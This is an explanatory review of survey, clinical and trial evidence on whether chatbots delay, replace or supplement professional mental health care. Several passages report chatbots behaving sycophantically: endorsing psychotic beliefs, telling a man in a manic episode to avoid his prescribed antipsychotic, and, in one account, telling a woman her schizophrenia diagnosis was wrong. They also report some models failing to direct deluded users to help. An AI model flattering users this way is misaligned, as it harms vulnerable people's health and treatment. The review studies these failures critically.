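# Chatbots and professional mental health care: do they delay or replace treatment?

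## How many people use chatbots for mental health, and what counts as displacing care

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have begun to talk to chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, about low mood, anxiety and other troubles. They might otherwise have taken these troubles to a friend, a doctor or a therapist, or kept them to themselves. Mental health professionals disagree about the consequences. Some warn that chatbots delay or replace treatment, especially for people who are seriously ill. Others answer that most users would not have had professional care anyway, or that a chatbot may lead them to seek it.

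General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, handle many tasks and were not designed for counselling. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer friendship, romance or role-play. Therapy apps are made to provide mental health support, often through a chatbot that follows a therapeutic method. These categories overlap in practice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists Replika alongside the therapy app Woebot as a product marketed for mental health support. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the demand for mental health support from chatbots to a shortage of providers, growing loneliness, and a health care system that discourages providers from accepting insurance.

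Professional help-seeking means contacting a psychologist, psychiatrist, therapist, counsellor or doctor about one's mental health. Serious mental illness means a mental disorder that severely impairs daily life, typically schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression. Surveys of chatbot use seldom identify people with serious mental illness. Researchers more often use a distress screener, a short questionnaire that scores symptoms of depression and anxiety. The screener does not give a diagnosis, so a high score may reflect bipolar disorder, a bereavement or a bad month at work.

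### Displacement, supplement and added access

Displacement means that a person gets less professional care, or gets it later, than they would have without the chatbot. It is hard to observe because researchers cannot see what the person would have done otherwise. For example, a woman with panic attacks might start talking to ChatGPT in March and see a therapist in September. A researcher who knows only those dates cannot tell whether the chatbot displaced care. If she would otherwise have gone in April, the chatbot delayed her treatment by five months. If worry about the fees would have kept her away until September anyway, it displaced nothing. If she went only because the chatbot urged her to, it led her to get more care, or to get it sooner.

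A chatbot is a supplement when someone uses it alongside professional care that continues unchanged, for instance by talking to it between weekly sessions. Added access is chatbot support, of whatever quality, for someone who would otherwise have had no professional care. For example, a man with schizophrenia who confides in a chatbot and would never have gone to a clinic has added access, even though his schizophrenia remains untreated.

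Displaced care can be delayed, never sought, or abandoned after it has begun. Researchers can detect delay only if they know when a person would otherwise have gone. In a short study, care never sought is easy to confuse with delay, because someone who has not seen a therapist by the day of the interview may still see one the month after. Abandoned treatment, in which people who already had a therapist or a prescription stop, is the easiest of the three to look for because researchers can compare against earlier visits. But people leave therapy for many reasons, including recovery.

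### The scale of use

The main figures for young people in the United States come from two surveys by RAND, a research organisation. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, when feeling sad, angry or nervous. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked 1,009 people of the same ages a similar question in November 2025 and found that the share had risen to 19.2%. RAND estimated in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that this share represents about 8.2 million young people.

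Some of that rise may come from changes to the questions. Between the two surveys, the researchers added "stressed" to the list of feelings and Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples of chatbots. RAND describes the surveys as a year apart, but the fieldwork dates are closer to nine months apart. Regular use barely changed. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, which works out at 8.6% of all respondents. In the later one, 42.8% of users did, or 8.2% of all respondents. Nearly all the growth was therefore among people who used chatbots for this purpose less than once a month, and they are unlikely to have replaced a therapist with one.

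RAND compared the 19.2% with the 19.8% of young people who had received counselling from a mental health professional. The similarity is weak evidence on whether chatbots replace counselling. The counselling figure comes from a different source, and McBain and colleagues warn that the measures "are not equivalent", because counselling is formal clinical care while their own question covered any request for advice. The totals also don't show how many young people belong to both groups.

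The later survey, by McBain and colleagues, has some evidence on whether people who use chatbots for mental health advice also talk to physicians. Of respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with about 17% of those who had not. After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, region, and whether the respondent lived in a metropolitan area, the odds of having used a chatbot this way were 1.89 times as high in the group that had talked to a physician (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

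The simplest explanation for the ratio is that young people who feel worse are more likely both to use chatbots and to see doctors. The researchers did not measure symptoms or ask which came first, so the ratio is not evidence that chatbots send people to doctors. It does suggest that chatbot users and patients are not separate populations. Even so, the published percentages imply that only about 30% of the chatbot users had spoken to a physician in those six months. It is unknown whether the other 70% needed to. Some of them may have been seeing a counsellor, since the paper is inconsistent about whether the question referred to a clinician or a physician.

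Among users in the later survey, 63.3% had told no one about their chatbot use, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were no more likely than other users to have told anybody. A clinician may therefore not know that a patient is getting advice from a chatbot, and clinic staff would struggle to notice if chatbot use were displacing care.

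Estimates vary widely by country and probably by the question asked. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% used chatbots for this purpose. Nearly all of these users were also getting help from friends, family or professional services, and around two-thirds still wanted more. RAND asked about advice when feeling sad or stressed, which is broader than "mental health support", so many teenagers who would say yes to RAND's question might say no to one about support.

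People in greater distress are more likely to turn to AI for support. Dorit Hadar Shoval, a psychologist at Tel Hai College, and colleagues (2026) surveyed 584 Israeli adults for *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* and measured their distress with the DASS-21, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. Overall, 29.3% had used generative AI at least once for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, compared with 47.0% of those with severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of use. People with an anxious attachment style, who tend to fear rejection, were also more likely to use AI this way, but their higher distress largely accounted for the difference. People who avoid closeness were less likely to use it than others with the same level of distress.

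The 47% covers only severely distressed people who use AI, so describing it as "nearly half" of severely distressed people is too broad. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds* (2026), the team recruited its sample through an online panel in November 2025 and included only people who had used a general chatbot or similar tool in the previous year. Only 66 participants had severe distress, so the 47% represents about 31 people, and even a random sample of 66 would have a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. Hadar Shoval told the newspaper that the sample does not represent all Israelis and that the team had measured emotional stress, not mental illness.

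### A worked example: the KFF poll

The poll that comes closest to measuring displacement is by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, which interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults online and by telephone between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the previous year, 29% had used AI for information or advice about their physical health and 16% about their mental health; 32% had done at least one. In a separate poll of 2,480 adults in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information of any sort at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

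Young adults and uninsured adults were the most likely to use chatbots for mental health. The share was 28% at ages 18 to 29, 18% at ages 30 to 49, and 8% at age 50 and older. It was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults, and it was higher among Black (21%) and Hispanic (19%) adults than among White adults (12%). These differences are related, since younger adults and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured.

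The higher rate among the uninsured fits the idea of added access. The reasons people gave may also fit, but they cover all health uses of AI, not just mental health. KFF put the question to 458 people who had used AI for any health matter, 224 of whom had asked only about physical health. Of all those who had used AI for health, 65% named quick or immediate information or support as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Cost and access mattered too, as 19% could not afford a provider and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These figures rose to 29% and 38% among users under 30, and to 32% and 25% among users with household incomes below $40,000. The published figures do not separate mental from physical health, and people's reasons for asking a chatbot about panic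 attacks could be quite different from their reasons for asking about a blood test.

In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had used AI for mental health said they later followed up with a mental health professional. The other 58% did not, according to KFF's news release on the poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). The 58% figure is not necessarily a measure of displaced care.

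Among 1,000 adults who match the poll, about 160 would have used AI for mental health. Of those, 67 would have later seen a professional and 93 (58%) would not, which is roughly 9% of all adults. The 58% comes from only 234 respondents and has a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way, so the 93 could be anywhere from 80 to about 106, before allowing for error in the 16% who used AI.

Those 93 people fall into three groups. Some needed no professional care, like a student who wanted to calm down before an exam. Others needed care but would not have sought it anyway, like an uninsured worker with depression who had already ruled out therapy because of its cost. For them, the chatbot added access to support. The rest would have sought professional care without the chatbot, like a man who was about to book an appointment but decided not to when he felt better after an evening with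 ChatGPT. Chatbots displaced care only for this last group. The table gives two invented ways of dividing the 93 people among the three groups.

| Per 1,000 adults, did not follow up | If displacement is rare | If displacement is common |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no professional care | 50 | 20 |
| Needed care, would not have sought it anyway | 38 | 28 |
| Would have sought care without the chatbot | 5 | 45 |
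| Total | 93 | 93 |

KFF's poll answers would be the same in both columns, even though displacement is nine times as frequent in the right-hand column as in the left. The poll shows that at most roughly 9% of adults used AI and lost professional care altogether, and the true figure could be zero. The higher follow-up rate among people who asked about physical health (58%) is little help in estimating displacement, because doctors are easier to reach than therapists with or without AI.

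Displacement may also have affected some of the 67 who did see a professional, because they may have gone months later than they would have without the chatbot. Others may have gone sooner because of it. Seven percent of all adults, more than four in ten of the mental health users, had asked AI for help in deciding whether to seek professional mental health care. A chatbot could plausibly push someone either way, and KFF did not ask what it advised. Timing also makes the count less exact, because the 93 would include a person who first consulted a chatbot in February 2026 and saw a therapist in April.

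To choose between the two columns, researchers need to know what users would have done without a chatbot. They can ask users whether their visits have changed, as Ueda and colleagues did, or compare users with similar people who had no access to one.

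## The case that chatbots delay or replace treatment

Clinicians who warn that chatbots could displace treatment worry most about people with serious mental illness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, argues in the university's *New research* that doctors already know enough to call chatbots "risky if you have a severe mental illness", naming schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He also says he is "fundamentally sceptical about replacing a trained psychotherapist with an AI chatbot".

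The argument is that chatbots can keep these patients from getting the treatment they need. A psychiatrist can question a false belief, notice that someone is getting worse, and start medication. A chatbot offers company and advice at any hour for little or no money, and it tends to agree with the user. Someone who finds that sufficient may not see a doctor until a crisis, and someone already in treatment may drop it. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls chatbots "tragically incompetent at providing reality testing", or helping people check their beliefs against the facts.

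The American Psychological Association (APA) took a milder position in its November 2025 advisory. It accepted that a chatbot may be a "supportive adjunct, not substitute" for someone seeing a therapist, and told the public not to rely on chatbots for psychological treatment. It also urged researchers to study how chatbots affect care-seeking, so it did not treat displacement as established.

### How a chatbot could keep someone from care

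People make appointments partly because they are distressed, and a chatbot may relieve the distress without treating the illness. A man with depression who cannot sleep might write to ChatGPT every night, feel calmer, and keep putting off the call to a clinic. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of humanlike technology, warns that chatbots may postpone referral to a human when a patient's depression and suicidal thoughts are getting worse. This mechanism is plausible but hard to test, because some people who feel better have good reason not to see anyone.

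A chatbot can recommend professional help, but the user may not welcome the suggestion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review by Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), describes interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Most spoke well of the experience, but some felt rejected when a safety message interrupted the conversation at their lowest point, and one began to censor what they wrote.

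Agreement is a more serious problem when users believe that they are not ill or do not need medication, as many people do in a manic or psychotic episode. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, for example through hallucinations or delusions, which are fixed false beliefs.) Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which makes chatbots tend to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. A friend or a doctor would probably argue with a patient who wanted to stop taking an antipsychotic, but a sycophantic chatbot might give the patient more reasons to stop.

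Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who studies early psychosis, thinks chatbots lead people to stop their medication more often than the press coverage suggests. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, he distinguishes cases in which a chatbot strengthens someone's unusual ideas from cases in which it persuades someone with an existing psychotic disorder to stop their medication. He considers the second "probably the more common type" but gives no count.

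The best-known example is a family member's account in Al-Sibai's news article *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*. A woman said that her sister had managed schizophrenia with medication for years before becoming absorbed in ChatGPT. She said that ChatGPT told her sister the diagnosis was wrong, and that her sister stopped the medication and began sending their mother aggressive messages. Girgis called this outcome the "greatest danger" he could imagine the technology posing to someone with a mental illness. OpenAI replied that it had built in safeguards against reinforcing harmful ideas. The article includes no transcript or medical record, and the order of events is uncertain. Denying the illness can be an early sign of relapse, so the sister may have been getting worse before ChatGPT agreed with her.

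*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case that is better documented because the patient gave his doctors a transcript. He was a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who had taken a large dose of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he barely slept, came to believe that his brain had been perfected, and talked at length to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as evidence that he still had some. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. He declined the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

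The doctors then detained him under mental health law, and he accepted olanzapine on admission. If the chatbot delayed his medication, it did so only briefly, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of the episode. The patient later wrote that he had begun "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors". He also put the same prompt into a different chatbot, which suggested speaking to a health professional.

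Keeping chatbot use secret stops other people from correcting bad advice, although it does not displace care by itself. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman with bipolar disorder that the side effects of lithium outweigh its benefits. If her psychiatrist knows only that she is missing doses, he may change the dose and never discuss the advice. Most of the young users in RAND's survey had told nobody about their chatbot use, and the APA advises clinicians to ask about it. Family and friends can matter as much as doctors. In Shah and Morrin's case, the man's partner and a friend took him to hospital.

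Habit could draw people away from human help even if the chatbot never gives bad advice. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people come across emotional support from AI while using it for something else. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a tense email, for instance, may end up complaining about a colleague and receive a kind reply. A good experience makes the person more likely to turn to AI for support again.

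Their main evidence is a 28-day experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and asked them at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group, which suggests that the shift depended on what people talked about.

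The experiment is good evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters can change whom people say they want to talk to, but much weaker evidence that chatbots delay or replace treatment. "A human" could mean a friend or a sister as well as a therapist, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour. A preference for chatbots may also not extend to serious symptoms, so a person who would rather tell ChatGPT about a quarrel may still see a psychiatrist about hearing voices.

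### How ChatGPT responds to psychotic messages

In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts*, Shen, Jutla and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT goes along with psychotic beliefs. They wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, such as paranoia, grandiosity or disorganised speech, and paired each with a control message of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they submitted all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, producing 474 replies. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it. Girgis was one of the researchers, so the test is not fully independent of his warnings.

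Gratzer, a psychiatrist who writes a weekly digest of new research, quotes one of the exchanges. ChatGPT was told that a "cosmic council" had appointed the user to guide humanity and was asked what the user's priorities should be. It called this an "incredible—and profound—calling" and listed priorities.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. The table gives the odds of a less appropriate rating for a psychotic message relative to a control message, with each version analysed separately.

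| ChatGPT version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid default at the time) | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
| GPT-4o (previous paid default) | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| Free version | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

In the researchers' main analysis, which covered all three versions together, the odds ratio for the free version was 25.84. News coverage has cited both figures, often as "times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of control messages had received a poor rating, odds 26 times as high would mean a poor rating for about 58% of psychotic messages, nearly 12 times the control rate.

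In *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, Jutla told Dolan (2026) that the team found no real difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, even though OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. The free version was clearly worse than the paid GPT-5, which is a particular concern because people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor. Jutla added that the test may understate the problem because the researchers sent only single messages, while the reported cases involved very long conversations.

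OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the results came out, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Later tests suggest that some newer models respond much better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed passages from the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. GPT-4o showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%. The researchers chose harmful passages, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter. When they added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

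The most relevant question about whether a chatbot delays or replaces treatment is whether it directs the user to help. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of conversations in which a user expressed similar distress with and without a delusion. The six models they tested recognised the distress about equally well in both, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to professional or other support when a delusion was present. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely avoided this failure, while the smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, did badly. The danger depends heavily on which chatbot a person uses, so a case involving GPT-4o is a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 would respond.

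### Why delay costs more in serious mental illness

A person with mild depression may recover during a three-month wait for treatment. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder seldom resolve without treatment, and someone can lose a job, a home or their life because of an untreated episode. Psychiatrists measure the delay in treating psychosis as the duration of untreated psychosis, the time between the first clear psychotic symptoms and the start of adequate treatment, usually with antipsychotic medication. This delay often lasts months.

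Studies of people in a first episode of psychosis have repeatedly found that those who waited longer for treatment tend to have more severe symptoms later and a lower chance of remission. The association is modest, and most of the evidence is observational because researchers cannot ethically make patients wait. Some of the association may reflect the type of illness, since people whose psychosis develops slowly tend to reach care late and to do worse once they are in treatment. People who arrive late are also further into the illness when researchers first assess them. Early treatment probably helps, but researchers cannot tell from the association alone how much harm an extra month of delay does.

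Girgis describes belief in an unusual idea as a scale from 1% to 100% conviction, and regards it as reversible at any point below 100%. Once conviction is complete, he thinks medication can control the psychosis but the person will always be vulnerable to relapse. On this view, a chatbot that moves someone from 99% to 100% would do lasting damage, so the time to intervene is before that. For bipolar disorder, Gratzer quotes a commentary by the psychiatrist Robert Post, who argues that patients who start lithium after a first manic episode have a much milder course than those who start after several. However, people who have already had several episodes may have a more severe illness, which weakens the comparison.

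Chatbots could affect this early period. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often look up their strange experiences online before they see a professional, and many now ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine.

Hospital records from Tennessee lend this some support. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Of these, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The researchers did not report how long patients had gone untreated, so they cannot show whether chatbots lengthened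 the delay before treatment. Most of the 28 patients (24) had also received outpatient mental health treatment at some point.

### What clinicians have seen

Østergaard and two colleagues conducted a similar search in Denmark, which Petrova (2026) describes in detail in *AI and mental health*. They searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated by the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read each of these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

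They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the 126. Delusions had worsened in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury. Five patients had aggravated an eating disorder by using a chatbot to count calories. The notes also recorded 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely, and another 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

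Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so 38 out of 54,000, or 0.07%, is not a rate of harm. The notes cover only patients who happened to mention chatbots and whose clinician wrote it down. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Clinicians are also more likely to record a conversation that fed a delusion than one about a shopping list, so the 30% figure is not the share of chatbot users who were harmed. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated anyway.

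The Danish records tell us even less about whether chatbots replace care. Everyone in them was already a psychiatric patient, so the study could not include anyone whom a chatbot had kept out of care altogether. The researchers looked for worsening symptoms, and they had no comparison group for estimating how many appointments or prescriptions chatbot users would have kept up without chatbots.

The American Psychological Association (APA)'s survey of psychologists has a similar limitation. In April 2026 the APA invited more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists, and 1,242 took part, a completion rate of 6.3%. Psychologists with strong views about chatbots may have been more likely to reply. According to Kahlon and colleagues, 77% had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. In the APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 35%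 reported patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional, and 39% had talked to patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves.

These percentages are shares of psychologists, and the share of patients could be far smaller. If every psychologist saw 43 patients and 1 patient in 100 used a chatbot as an additional professional, about 35% of psychologists would have at least one such patient. These patients were also still in therapy and used the chatbot as an "additional" professional, which suggests that it supplemented their treatment more than it replaced it.

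Psychologists saw both benefits and harms. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had seen patients feel supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. The association also reports that 36% saw patients become dependent on a chatbot and 15% saw patients develop distorted thinking or delusions. It notes that these figures exclude people who talked to a chatbot but never contacted a psychologist.

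### What patients would otherwise have done

The main objection to the warning is that cases and clinicians' impressions cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Girgis himself says that stopping medication is "extremely common in psychosis", so the woman with schizophrenia might have stopped hers anyway. The man in Shah and Morrin's report refused olanzapine again during a later hospital stay, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use, so he might also have refused it the first time without ChatGPT's encouragement.

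People found support for their delusions before chatbots existed. Girgis recalls patients whose unusual ideas had grown stronger through online articles and videos. He thinks chatbots have a similar but more powerful effect, because people absorb a humanlike reply more readily than an article. If he is right, a chatbot's effect on treatment should, for many patients, be compared with the effect of searching the web. A chatbot that tells the user to see a doctor could even do better than a search.

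Gaps in what clinicians know could bias their impressions in either direction. They never meet people who stayed home because a chatbot was enough, which would lead them to underestimate how often chatbots replace treatment. They may also not learn that a chatbot persuaded a new patient to come in, because few clinics ask, which would make chatbots look worse than they are.

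## The case that chatbots help people who would otherwise get no care

Many people with mental health problems would get no professional care even without chatbots, because they cannot afford it, face a long wait or are too ashamed to ask. Defenders of chatbots add that most users know a chatbot's limits and still turn to a professional when their problems become serious. They also point to trials of mental health chatbots that found modest improvements in symptoms. If they are right, chatbots mostly widen access or supplement existing care, and discouraging their use would leave many people without any help.

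### How much mental illness goes untreated

SAMHSA (2026), the US government agency for mental health and substance use, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025. It estimates that 20.6% of adults had a mental illness in the previous year, including 6.9% with serious mental illness. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two.

| US adults, 2025 | Total | Treated in the past year | Not treated |
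|---|---|---|---|
| Any mental illness | 54.6 million | 27.8 million (50.9%) | 26.8 million |
| Serious mental illness | 18.2 million | 12.3 million (67.7%) | 5.9 million |
| Less severe mental illness | 36.4 million | 15.5 million (43%) | 20.9 million |

Nearly four in five untreated adults therefore had a less severe illness. Two-thirds of adults with serious mental illness received treatment, so we can be less sure that people in this group would have had no care without a chatbot. The treated group may also include people who saw a doctor once and never went back.

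SAMHSA also asked people why they had not received treatment they felt they needed. Cost was a reason for 61.4%, lack of time for 48.3%, and not knowing how or where to get treatment for 44.9%. A free chatbot on a phone avoids these problems. Insurance makes a large difference even when people are in danger. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) found that 53.8% of these adults who had insurance had received treatment, compared with 26.1% of those who did not. KFF's finding that uninsured adults are about twice as likely as insured adults to use chatbots for mental health fits this pattern.

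The most common reason, given by 72.9%, was that people thought they should be able to handle the problem on their own. Someone who feels this way might accept help from a chatbot but not from a therapist. But the chatbot might also make it easier to cope alone for longer than is wise.

If chatbots were displacing care on a large scale, treatment rates might have fallen as chatbot use grew. The US figures cannot show whether they did, because SAMHSA changed its treatment questions in June 2024. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the 2025 treatment estimates are not comparable with those from earlier years.

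Care is much scarcer in poorer countries. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) cites an average of one mental health professional per 100,000 people in low-income regions, compared with 60 in high-income countries.

Hao Yu, a Harvard Medical School researcher who worked on RAND's surveys of young people, argues that chatbots could help fill the gap in mental health care. Interviewed in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), he says that there is an acute shortage of psychiatrists, especially child psychiatrists, and that only half of those with mental health needs receive treatment. A chatbot is patient, needs no appointment and is available at any hour, which he thinks matters most in rural areas with few clinicians. He supports using chatbots this way only if their advice is sound. He says there is little evidence on whether AI companies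 have kept their promises to install safeguards, and he wants parents and doctors to ask young people about their chatbot use.

Yu shows that chatbots could reach many people who have no care, but the people who actually talk to chatbots about their mental health could come mainly from the half who are already in treatment.

### Shame, effort and cost

Many young people find a chatbot easier to talk to than a psychologist. Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes Européens* (2026) presents a January 2026 online panel survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. France's privacy regulator and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned the survey. Among the 1,000 French respondents, 51% said it was easy to talk about their problems with AI tools, and 37% said the same of a psychologist. Friends (68%) and parents (61%) ranked above both.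 Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) gives the French percentages as if they covered all four countries. In Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 56% to 57% found AI easy to talk to, and 32% to 38% said the same of a psychologist.

The difference was similar among French respondents who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, an anxiety screener. In this group, 58% found AI easy to talk to, while 55% said so of friends, 42% of a psychologist and 36% of parents.

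Finding a chatbot easy to talk to can lead someone towards professional care or away from it. A 16-year-old who has told nobody about her panic attacks may practise describing them to ChatGPT and then be able to tell a doctor. Another may feel that she has now told someone and not seek further help. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show which is more common.

Survey responses from France suggest that people can find AI easy to talk to and still be willing to see a psychologist. Among French respondents who were seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist, 74% found it easy to talk to a psychologist and 62% found it easy to talk to AI. Both figures are higher than the averages for all French respondents. Some people who expect a psychologist to be hard to talk to have probably never met one.

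Ipsos BVA also asked 475 French respondents who had used AI for personal problems why they did so. About half (51%) chose its constant availability, and 40% said it was easier than talking to a real person. Only 19% said seeing a therapist cost too much, and 16% said they did not dare see one. These two reasons come closest to suggesting that chatbots reach people who would otherwise get no care, and they were more common among respondents with high anxiety scores (27% and 22%). For most of these young users, though, the appeal was convenience or privacy, which could also attract someone who is able to see a therapist.

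### What people still take to a professional

Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who had a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and who used general chatbots for support. Some described chatbots as a way to cope while waiting for care. One woman was in a family conflict when a service told her she would have to wait "maybe four months or more", so she talked to ChatGPT. Others used chatbots to break a worry into steps, or to say things they were embarrassed to tell a doctor.

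Participants thought chatbots were useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for crises, trauma and complicated problems with other people. Nine of the 20 said they would want a human in a crisis. The woman on the waiting list said she would phone her GP if she were suicidal. A man with anxiety told his counsellor about the chatbot, and although she "wasn't very happy", he continued both counselling and medication.

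These are sensible limits, but the participants were mostly describing what they would do in a crisis, and people in a crisis do not always do what they had planned. The woman on the waiting list herself said that someone who is suicidal may lack the insight to accept help. Many participants had also learned what a chatbot lacks by comparing it with therapy, which someone who has never had therapy cannot do.

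Many people who use chatbots for mental health support seem to have had therapy, at least among those who answer surveys. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 349 Belgians who had used AI chatbots for this purpose, mostly ChatGPT, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 276 members of the public, 42% were in psychological treatment and another 40% had been in the past. Of the 73 psychology students, 29% were in treatment and another 29% had been. The researchers recruited the public through LinkedIn, at lectures, and through notices at the end of newspaper and magazine articles, which probably attracted people interested in mental health, so the true share of users who have had treatment may be much lower.

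If most users already have or have had a therapist, chatbots are supplementing care more often than they are reaching people without any. That weakens the argument that chatbots fill a treatment gap, but it is still good news for anyone worried that they replace therapy. The 40% who had previously been in treatment are harder to interpret. Some will have finished therapy and recovered, but others may have stopped because they preferred the chatbot, and one respondent claimed to get more from it than from years of therapy. Most of those currently in treatment (64%) had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

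The survey of secondary school students in England supports the same conclusion. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support in the past year, 46.1% had also used formal services such as health or social care. Only 52 students, about 8%, had used only AI. The researchers conclude that AI supplements other support rather than replacing it, which goes somewhat further than their data allow. They did not ask whether students had used services less since they began talking to AI, and they counted friends, family and websites as other support. They also collected the data in early 2025, when fewer teenagers were using chatbots for mental health support.

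### Whether chatbots relieve symptoms

Added access is worth little if the support does not help. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 14 randomised trials of generative AI chatbots. It expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the chatbot and comparison groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

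| Outcome | Effect in favour of chatbots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.30 | 0.004 to 0.59 |
| Depression | 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.96 |
| Anxiety | 0.43 | −0.18 to 1.03 |
| Negative mood | 0.28 | −0.45 to 1.02 |
| Stress | 0.10 | −0.21 to 0.41 |

An effect of 0.49 would mean that about 69% of people in the chatbot group were less depressed afterwards than the average person in the comparison group, where 50% would mean no benefit. That would be worthwhile for something that costs almost nothing. But the results varied so much that Zhang and colleagues expect the true effect in a new setting to lie anywhere between −0.85, a substantial harm, and 1.67, a very large benefit. They rated none of the 14 trials as low risk for bias. They also found signs that trials with favourable results were more likely to be published, although correcting for this did not shrink the estimate.

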